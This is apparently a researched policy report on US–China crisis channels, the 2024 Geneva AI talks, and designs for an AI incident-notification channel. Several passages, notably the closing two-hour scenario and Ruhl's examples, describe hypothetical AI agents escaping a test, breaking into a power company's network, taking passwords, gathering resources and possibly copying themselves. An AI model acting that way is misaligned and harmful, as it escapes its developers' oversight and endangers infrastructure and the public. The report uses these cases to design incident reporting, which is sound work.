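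This break was much narrower than the one in 2022. Biden and Xi met in Peru that same week, and Biden said that "at multiple levels our leaders are now regularly talking to one another". The two militaries also held their annual maritime safety meeting that month, so officers could still talk to each other despite the minister's refusal. But American officials admitted that the talks themselves accomplished little.

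### A second repair under Trump

CSIS, an American think tank, assessed in May 2025 that military communication had been "limited" since Donald Trump returned to office that January. The story *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) also reports the think tank's view that the two countries had no crisis management channels. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the telephone link still existed. Politico, quoted by The Watch, made the more careful judgement that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a "reliable" crisis link, either between the most senior officials or between the forces at sea and in the air.

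Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and eased their trade dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia the next day. In early November, Hegseth said they had agreed to set up channels between the two militaries, although on paper his department had already had such a channel for 17 years.

On 28 July 2026 Alvaro Smith, a US deputy assistant defense secretary, said that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", as Robson (2026) reported for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. He was speaking at a Chinese embassy event for the anniversary of the PLA's founding, where he was unlikely to bring up unanswered calls. At the same event the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement but named Taiwan as one of four "red lines".

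Better relations between the leaders explain the repair of military contacts at least as well as Trump's earlier pressure does. Hegseth and Dong reached their agreement only after the presidents had eased the trade dispute, and the contacts of 2023 also returned after a summit. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand, suggested that Trump's tougher approach had helped create room for military cooperation. "Power respects power," he told Robson, arguing that Washington had shown its resolve by accepting some of the costs of the dispute and could now offer better military relations.

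### The unsigned memorandum

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese and US officials were discussing ways to improve their military channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding "as soon as possible".

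Both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that also covers the new channel for AI incidents. The report says the promise to sign a memorandum came from the Chinese foreign ministry, whose one-page statement gave few details.

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which first met two days before Milley's call of October 2020, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. This was only its fourth meeting in six years, although the Pentagon calls the meetings annual. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China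 Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The report draws on the Pentagon's account and does not mention the signing of any agreement.

China's account was vaguer. Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesperson, said on 13 November that the meeting covered carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation (Global Times, 2026).

Two days later the memorandum was still under negotiation. Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to unnamed sources cited by the South China Morning Post, whose report was relayed by the Russian magazine Profil. The negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week.

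They appear to have missed that date. The presidents met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". At a three-way summit with Russia the same day, Xi was still calling for countries to establish mechanisms for crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the next day, lists the year's military contacts in some detail, including the November working group and a Chinese theatre commander's meeting with American officers in Canada. It doesn't mention a signed memorandum, which would have been the most important item on the list. Neither government has announced a signing since.

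Routine military contact has continued in the meantime. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for the annual session under the maritime agreement. They reviewed how the two militaries had followed the rules for sea and air encounters, and exchanged ideas for the 2027 working group, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

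The best available explanation for the ten-week delay comes from a single report with unnamed sources. If it is correct, the two countries have switched roles since they negotiated the telephone link, when the Pentagon waited four years for a signature.

The text of the memorandum is not public. To help in a case like February 2023, it would have to limit each side's freedom to refuse a call, or at least let the caller send a written explanation without waiting for a minister to agree to talk. The two sides may soon have an occasion to sign it. When Chen spoke on 13 November, the questioner cited reports that the US defense secretary and the commander of American forces in the Pacific might visit China. Chen did not confirm the visits but said the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogue at different levels.

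## 2023–2024: The first US–China government talks on AI risk

The Woodside summit of November 2023 revived military contacts between the United States and China and led to their first government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Biden left office in January 2025, the two governments had no agreed way to tell each other about an AI incident.

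### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Washington proposed the talks. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council (NSC), recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the proposal the "cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. Chinese officials later concluded that talking had little downside and that other countries expected the two top AI powers to show leadership. National security adviser Jake Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart then prepared a proposal for the two presidents.

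The public agreement was one sentence long. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) pointed out in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* that the sentence left the form and subject of the talks open. The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside matters such as drug control. It was also unclear who would represent China in the talks. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had written most of the country's AI rules, but the science ministry had led the delegation to an AI safety summit in Britain earlier that month.

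Washington wanted to discuss the most serious dangers of advanced AI systems. Before the Geneva meeting, an American official told reporters that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict" (NY1, *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Beijing wanted a say in global AI rules and relief from the export controls.

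Some American officials had also hoped for an emergency line. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times article of May 2026, reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared convinced at Woodside that the two countries needed "a red phone for AI". Sullivan told the newspaper that they accepted the need for cooperation "at a conceptual level" but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans. Neither government publicly promised such a line.

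### The meeting in Geneva

The two governments announced different agendas. American officials said they would discuss the risks of advanced systems, that they expected no concrete results, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry listed the risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item could include the American technology protection policies.

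About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technologies, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

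Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. But both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, according to The Japan Times.

### Two summaries of one meeting

The White House published its summary of the talks, or readout, as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese government's website carried Beijing's version in English, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

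| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
| Global rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with no forum named | A broadly accepted framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
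| Further contact | A need for open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | A continued commitment to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The US government did not explain what it meant by misuse of AI. Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, and suggested that the Biden administration had to raise these issues for domestic voters.

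Neither readout mentions loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The readouts also do not mention incidents or a procedure for reporting them. The American phrase about open lines of communication comes closest, but it names no office, telephone number or type of event. If the delegations discussed an emergency channel in Geneva, they did not disclose it publicly.

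### What participants said later

Two years later, four unnamed people who had attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to export controls. Everyone the newspaper quotes about the negotiations is American, and no comparable Chinese account has appeared.

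Sullivan thinks the Chinese officials meant what they said. In his view, they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks, because Chinese technologists follow American work closely.

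Chinese policy documents give Sullivan's view some support. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the same programme as Gewirtz, compared two versions of a safety framework written by bodies under the Cyberspace Administration. The 2024 version barely covered what Americans call AI safety, while the 2025 version gave more space to misuse and loss of control. People involved told him in 2025 that the subject was on the agenda but that they had not yet formed a view on it. Chinese engineers may well have understood the risk in 2024 while the diplomats in Geneva remained unconvinced.

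This disagreement could also make a crisis channel less effective. If Washington had reported in 2024 that an American AI agent had attacked a Chinese power company without orders, Chinese officials who considered loss of control theoretical might have taken the report as an excuse. The warning would then have failed at the sixth of the seven steps, being believed.

### Beijing's complaint

The Chinese officials had their own reasons to distrust the American agenda. The United States first restricted sales of high-end chips to China in October 2022 and updated the rules in October 2023, a month before the Woodside summit. In early 2024 Sullivan said more restrictions would follow, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. He defended the controls as narrow measures to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment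 from being used against the United States and its allies.

Chinese officials saw the talks and the export controls as connected. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They also had a tactical reason to be cautious, because agreeing with warnings about the dangers of advanced AI would have strengthened the American case for keeping advanced chips from China.

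Most Chinese experts cared chiefly about China's right to develop AI, according to Geopolitechs, whose author took part in several expert discussions before the Geneva meeting. Some thought China already regulated AI better than the United States. Chinese companies had to watermark AI content, check the legality of their training data and assess the safety of their models, while American companies had mostly made voluntary promises, and the next president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), cited experts who said China was open to cooperation but American "hegemony" undermined it.

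### The nuclear statement in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The presidents also stressed that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

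Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies. By agreeing to it with the United States, China would show that it differed from Russia.

It is not clear why Beijing changed its mind. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused to sign a similar pledge at a meeting in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan would not explain the change, replying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

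The statement commits the two countries to very little. It is political rather than legal, provides for no inspections and does not define human control. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that inform that decision. A president could comply with it while relying on AI to judge whether an enemy missile was approaching. The Los Angeles Times overstates the agreement when it writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

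Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement. They think the governments negotiated its timing and setting, since each already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. The announcement was a confidence-building measure because each government told the other something about how it meant to behave. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything in this field.

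It created no channel for AI or for reporting incidents. The presidents called for continued use of their existing diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial and financial channels. If the power-grid attack described at the start had happened between the two countries the next day, officials would have had to use an embassy, the Defense Telephone Link or another existing contact.

### Why no second round followed

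A second meeting had seemed likely. In August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing, and the two sides agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Neither government named a date. In May 2026 the Geneva meeting was still the only official dialogue of its kind, as Geopolitechs noted in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

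A common explanation for the talks' drift into politics and trade is that the two sides sent different kinds of experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also blame this mismatch.

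The published lists of participants only partly fit this explanation. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and the two leaders of the American team came from the White House and the State Department. The lists give agencies rather than individual specialists, so Singer may still be right about who spoke at the meeting.

Yang Tao, who led the Chinese team, came from the department that deals with the United States, whereas the ministry's arms control department usually negotiates on global AI governance. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about risk. The mismatch between the delegations therefore looks more like a result of the two governments' different aims than a separate cause of failure. Sending more Chinese engineers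 with the same instructions would probably not have helped.

Export controls made the talks harder, but Beijing was evidently still willing to reach agreements, at least when they required little of it. Singer writes that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, under which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Yet Wang Yi complained about American "suppression" of Chinese technology at the same August meeting where the two sides agreed on a second round, and Xi criticised the controls in Lima on the day of the nuclear statement.

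The US election explains the timing better. After August, the Biden administration had little more than two months until the vote, and Chinese officials had good reason to wait to see who would carry out any agreement. When Donald Trump won, Sullivan advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he told the Los Angeles Times that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Gewirtz remembers senior members of the new administration, including Vice President JD Vance, openly mocking AI safety. From January 2025, the main obstacle was therefore on the US side.

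The talks were already moving slowly before the election. The two governments took six months to get from Woodside to Geneva and another three to agree on a second round, without setting a date. Their different aims and Beijing's lack of urgency explain this better than the election does. Most of the evidence about Chinese motives comes from American officials, who had an interest in blaming Beijing for the meagre result, but the agendas both governments published before Geneva show the same difference in aims. A second round under Biden might have produced another carefully worded statement. An incident channel would have required Beijing to accept that an AI system could cause a crisis without anyone intending it, and there is little sign that it had done so by the end of 2024. Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026, after a new American model had alarmed both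 governments.

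## 2021–2026: Designs for an AI incident channel

Researchers began designing ways for governments to report AI incidents well before the Geneva talks of May 2024. The first proposals mainly concerned autonomous weapons and nuclear war. By the summer of 2026, newer proposals named the offices in Washington and Beijing that should exchange messages when an AI system escapes its developer's control. Nobody has tested these designs in a crisis, so the best available check is to compare them with the record of older hotlines.

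### Rules for autonomous weapons

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered what happens when autonomous ships and aircraft meet an adversary's forces in a disputed area. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous ship follows its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else. The adversary sees what the ship does and has to guess whether anyone ordered it.

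Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would agree on how autonomous craft should behave near each other. They might also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up consultations between their militaries, possibly with a hotline. The hotline was a minor part of the plan because predictable behaviour would leave governments with less to explain to each other.

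An advantage of the plan was that anyone nearby can see whether a drone follows the rules, even though its code is hidden. This doesn't apply to an AI agent in a computer network, because the victim may not notice the agent for days and its behaviour may not show who sent it.

The two authors acknowledged that incidents between the United States and China had continued despite existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air. They thought these agreements might still be a foundation for more, and noted that a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, had called for confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020. They also warned that states break rules that put their own forces at risk. In the First World War, submarines could follow the old rules for attacking merchant ships only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

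Founders Pledge later gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, according to the charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. After a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then discussed measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

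### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, brought AI companies into the discussion with a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on the workshop, and its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The participants proposed crisis hotlines and incident sharing, along with measures for calm periods, such as joint testing and exercises. They expected that companies could carry out some measures themselves, since most developers are not governments.

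The participants wanted hotlines partly to establish "who" or "what" had caused a military escalation. Their example was the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. An officer on a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted the system more than himself and kept quiet. An outsider would have found it hard to tell how far the system was to blame.

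Workshop participants left the main problems of incident sharing unresolved. They could not say which model behaviour counts as an incident, why a company or government would join, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They suggested treating a dangerous new capability differently from large-scale misuse of a model, and thought an AI incident team could work like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. The paper left out cyber risks on the grounds that they needed their own forum, but cyber incidents became central to the designs of 2026.

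### CATALINK: a line that survives damage

The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an American non-profit, has designed a hotline for nuclear crises called CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". It would connect heads of state and senior nuclear commanders. The institute wants "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, so that there is less to break or tamper with. It also wants to use open-source technology developed internationally, so that a government could inspect the system instead of trusting a rival's equipment.

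The Institute for Security and Technology says CATALINK would supplement the hotlines some governments already have and connect countries that have none. In a film for the institute, Rose Gottemoeller, who has written about the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, warns that existing channels are more fragile than people think. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) describes a November 2024 workshop where engineers and other specialists discussed adding satellite and mesh networks to CATALINK's design. In a mesh network, devices relay each other's messages, so a message can take another route if part of the network fails.

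CATALINK's designers had nuclear war in mind, but their work is also relevant to AI. An AI agent that spreads through telephone and internet companies could disable the lines officials need to discuss it. Participants in the 2023 workshop also expected interactive deepfakes, which are false voices or faces that can hold a conversation. An official who receives an unexpected call from a foreign minister would need proof that the caller is real, and CATALINK is meant to make messages verifiable.

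However, a more resilient line would not have helped in February 2023, when the American request arrived but the Chinese minister declined the call. CATALINK would also leave out the engineers who would be needed in many AI incidents.

### Ruhl's hotline on the Cold War model

Ruhl published his case for a US–China AI incidents hotline on the website Lawfare on 3 June 2024, twenty days after the Geneva meeting. In a note posted the same day, he said the article built on earlier work on hotlines at Founders Pledge, where he was a senior researcher. That work included "Call me, maybe?", a piece on crisis communication that he mentioned in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. The Lawfare article discloses that he also managed the fund that paid for CNAS's later study, so his support for an incidents agreement is not independent of CNAS's.

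Ruhl describes two situations. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that anything the drone does is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system built by a company in a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China might call the United States, and the two countries "may have only minutes" to respond.

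These situations call for different channels. The first needs an officer who can restrain nearby ships and aircraft, and the Defense Telephone Link already connects the two militaries. In the second, neither government controls the AI system, so the call would have to bring in people who can find it and shut it down, including the third country's government.

Ruhl would accept either a dedicated line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The second option largely avoids the objection that a new line would duplicate old ones. His model is the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which covered reporting nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline and giving warning of planned missile launches. An AI version could require each country to announce deployments of new military AI systems and major training runs, in which companies build new models.

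The advance notices would be the hardest part to negotiate. Ruhl points out that a US executive order already required companies to tell their own government about large training runs, but a government would risk more by telling its main rival. Notice of a missile launch gives the other side little except reassurance, because the launch is visible from outside, whereas a government that announces a training run could reveal when a competitor's next model is due.

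Ruhl concedes that Beijing has ignored crisis lines, including during the balloon incident, but argues that this may be an even stronger reason to build a shared habit of using them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* is more pessimistic and suggests that such an episode could foreshadow the disuse of an AI hotline. Ruhl's argument works if officials stay silent because they lack practice, but it is weaker if they refuse a call to make a political point, as the Chinese defence ministry said it did in 2023.

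### The July 2026 design: a notification channel

The most detailed proposal came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh recommend a dedicated, voluntary channel for urgent notices. It would carry technical facts about incidents and impose no enforceable obligations.

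The proposal defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not count. The channel would cover misuse by criminals or terrorists, stolen models and loss of control. Other mechanisms would handle attacks that are clearly the work of a state.

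Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests companies' advanced models with their agreement. The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and a similar AI centre could have a director from the department and a deputy from CAISI. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews AI models before release. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead, which would get messages to technical staff faster.

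Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to expect trouble with this division of labour. It lists nine US offices with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for talks with another country about reducing risk. China has a similar problem, with at least eight bodies involved. Naming two hosts in each capital would tell a foreign official whom to contact, but it would not by itself give those hosts authority over the other offices or the company that holds the evidence.

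Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing hotlines are too slow, lack technical expertise and agreed procedures, and have become entangled in politics. The argument about expertise is the strongest, because a defence ministry's switchboard is poorly suited to receiving computer logs. Their argument about speed is weaker than they suggest. They write that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, but that rule does not apply in a crisis.

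The political argument for civilian hosts is also uncertain. Its proponents say military contacts may be especially sensitive to disputes, but they acknowledge that no US–China channel is immune. When Beijing cancelled military dialogues in August 2022, it suspended civilian climate talks too. A civilian AI channel might survive the next dispute, but the record gives little assurance that it would.

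China might demand something in return for joining an AI incident channel, such as looser export controls. Elmgren and Koh argue that the best protection against this is for the US and Chinese governments to fear AI incidents about equally, since neither would then want to use access to the channel as leverage. They see signs of this on both sides. Anthropic's limited release of its model Mythos seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

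This answer is reasonable for the first years of a channel, when the fear is fresh, but less convincing for an actual incident. If an American AI agent is loose in Chinese networks, China needs the information much more than the United States does, and Washington could be tempted to ask for something in exchange.

Both countries have weak systems for companies to report AI incidents to their own governments. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that this could cause confusion, but argue that waiting for better systems would take too long. They would develop the domestic systems and the international channel at the same time.

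### The September 2026 design: a standing dialogue

Two months later, IAPS proposed a broader institution in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which Godek and Elmgren wrote for officials who were about to meet that month. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both IAPS proposals, so the second is best read as a development of the first.

The dialogue would have four tasks:

1. to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
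2. to exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. to set up procedures for incident notifications
4. to consult after an incident and review what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from inside and outside the military. The governments would introduce the structure in phases. The two countries would adapt their existing defence channels, which would continue to handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships.

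The model for an AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The maritime talks support this conclusion, but they have no procedure for contact during a crisis. An AI dialogue with the same format would therefore need notification procedures for crises.

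Including companies is a sensible change because they hold the logs and employ the people who understand the models. It also makes secrecy harder, since an engineer who explains how an agent escaped may be giving useful information to a foreign competitor in the same room.

The governments chose a similar combination that autumn. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes it as a formal dialogue with an emergency channel for incidents.

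### The three designs compared

| Choice | Ruhl (June 2024) | Elmgren and Koh (July 2026) | Godek and Elmgren (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new hotline, or an agreement to use existing ones | A dedicated notification channel | A standing dialogue that sets up notification procedures |
| What triggers a message | Accidents and unexpected behaviour; also planned training runs and deployments | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | The dialogue would develop shared definitions |
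| Misuse by third parties, stolen models | Includes a third country's runaway system; does not discuss theft | Both count | The dialogue would develop shared definitions |
| Civilian or military | Both | Civilian | Both in cybersecurity; defence channels handle drones, ships and other physical systems |
| Agencies | Names none | State Department and CAISI; Chinese foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration | Appointed leaders, with officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists in subgroups |
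| Speed | Possibly minutes | Faster than diplomatic cables and ordinary hotlines | Depends on the procedures |
| Content | Whether an action was unintended; advance notices | Technical facts about the incident | Risks, incidents and domestic rules; reviews afterwards |
| Routine use | Advance notices would provide some | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Regular meetings |
| Attribution | Not discussed | Excluded | Reviews might raise it |

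#### What should trigger a message

The designs overlap most on accidents and misuse by private groups. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also recommends organising the renewed dialogue around shared risks, including misuse by nonstate actors and malfunctions of advanced systems. *AI Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. A stolen model would fall into the first category, and an agent that attacks a power company without orders would fall into the second.

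It is harder to decide how serious an incident must be before a government sends a notice. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for international escalation and applied them to ten cases. Five cases called for escalation, two called for a lesser alert, and three were discarded. Under these criteria, some events are serious enough to escalate before anyone has found harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer.

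Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report any case of smallpox. They argue that early notice is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. Theft of model weights can meet all three conditions, since the developer can see that the files were taken but not what the thief does with them. Yet California's law on advanced AI requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage.

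Elmgren and Koh's definition falls between these approaches. It covers events that endanger life or property, even if they haven't yet caused harm, so a government could report stolen model weights before anyone had used them. But the event must also require an urgent, large-scale response, and officials could use that condition to justify not reporting a theft that had not yet caused harm. A short list of events that always require a notice would give officials less discretion over whether to report.

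A list would not settle every case. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to an autonomous agent that had acted against its intended purpose, and classed the case as only an alert. A channel could use a similar lower grade for near misses, so a government could report a contained escape without declaring an emergency. Elmgren and Koh plan three tiers, based on a distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing is continuous and meant for learning, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority.

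#### Whether to leave out attribution

If notices cannot contain accusations, officials can receive them without having to defend their government. The US messages to Russia in 2016 mixed technical data with an accusation, and Moscow denied everything. ChinaTalk draws another reason for caution from 2015, when Washington and Beijing promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. The promise depended on intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

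Gomez and colleagues found that a case of state-sponsored espionage with AI met their test for immediate escalation, but Elmgren and Koh's exclusion would send it elsewhere. The exclusion could also be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody may know whether a state is involved. A workable rule would let governments report any dangerous AI activity without saying who they think is behind it. If the evidence later pointed to a state, diplomats could take over the dispute while engineers kept exchanging technical data.

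#### How to keep a channel in use

Both IAPS designs include regular exchanges, so that officials know each other and notice when a contact has changed jobs. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments "need a habit of talking". Experience at the OSCE and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers suggests that regular exchanges help keep equipment working and contact details current, but not that they get an embarrassed government to answer.

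### A notification two hours after an escape

In the power-grid case at the start, several districts had already lost electricity, and a warning would be more useful before that. Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack into a simulated network. At 14:05 UTC the agent gets onto the open internet, and at 14:40 it enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. The developer notices at 14:50 and calls the US government at 15:10. The State Department sends this notice at 16:05, five past midnight in Beijing.

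| Text of the notice | What Washington knows and does not know | What it would hesitate to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a first notice of an AI incident. Some details may prove wrong. We will send an update by 18:05 UTC." | It knows that the agent has escaped, but not how serious the incident is. | Little, though the promised update may force it to disclose more. |
| "At 14:05 UTC an AI agent left a test run by a US company. At 14:40 it entered a network that appears to belong to an electricity company in Jiangsu." | It has the times from the developer's logs. It has inferred the network's owner from internet addresses. | The developer's name, and that the company was testing the agent's hacking skills. |
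| "We have found no evidence that a US government body directed this. We are still checking." | The developer says nobody gave such an order. The intelligence agencies have not yet replied. | Whether any agency had a part in the test. |
| "The agent obtained at least one password. We do not know whether it changed any control settings or copied itself elsewhere." | It knows about the password from the logs, which end at 15:20. | How capable the agent is. |
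| "The developer cut off the agent's access to its model at 15:20. This should have stopped it, but we cannot confirm that." | It knows that the developer cut the connection, but not whether the agent has found another model to use. | How the agent got out of the test. |
| "It used the four internet addresses attached. Please block them and keep your logs." | It has confirmed these four addresses. There may be others. | What else the company runs from those addresses. |
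| "It entered through a flaw in widely used software. Our engineers can discuss protective steps." | It knows roughly where the flaw is, but not whether a repair exists. | The exact flaw, which China could use against other networks. |
| "Please confirm receipt and name an engineer we can call tonight." | It does not know whether the right person is awake. | What US intelligence can already see of the Chinese network. |

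The fifth line depends on how such agents work. An agent like this one is a fairly small program that sends requests to a large model on the developer's computers, and it can usually do little without the model. If it had stolen the model's weights, or had access to another company's model, cutting that connection would not stop it.

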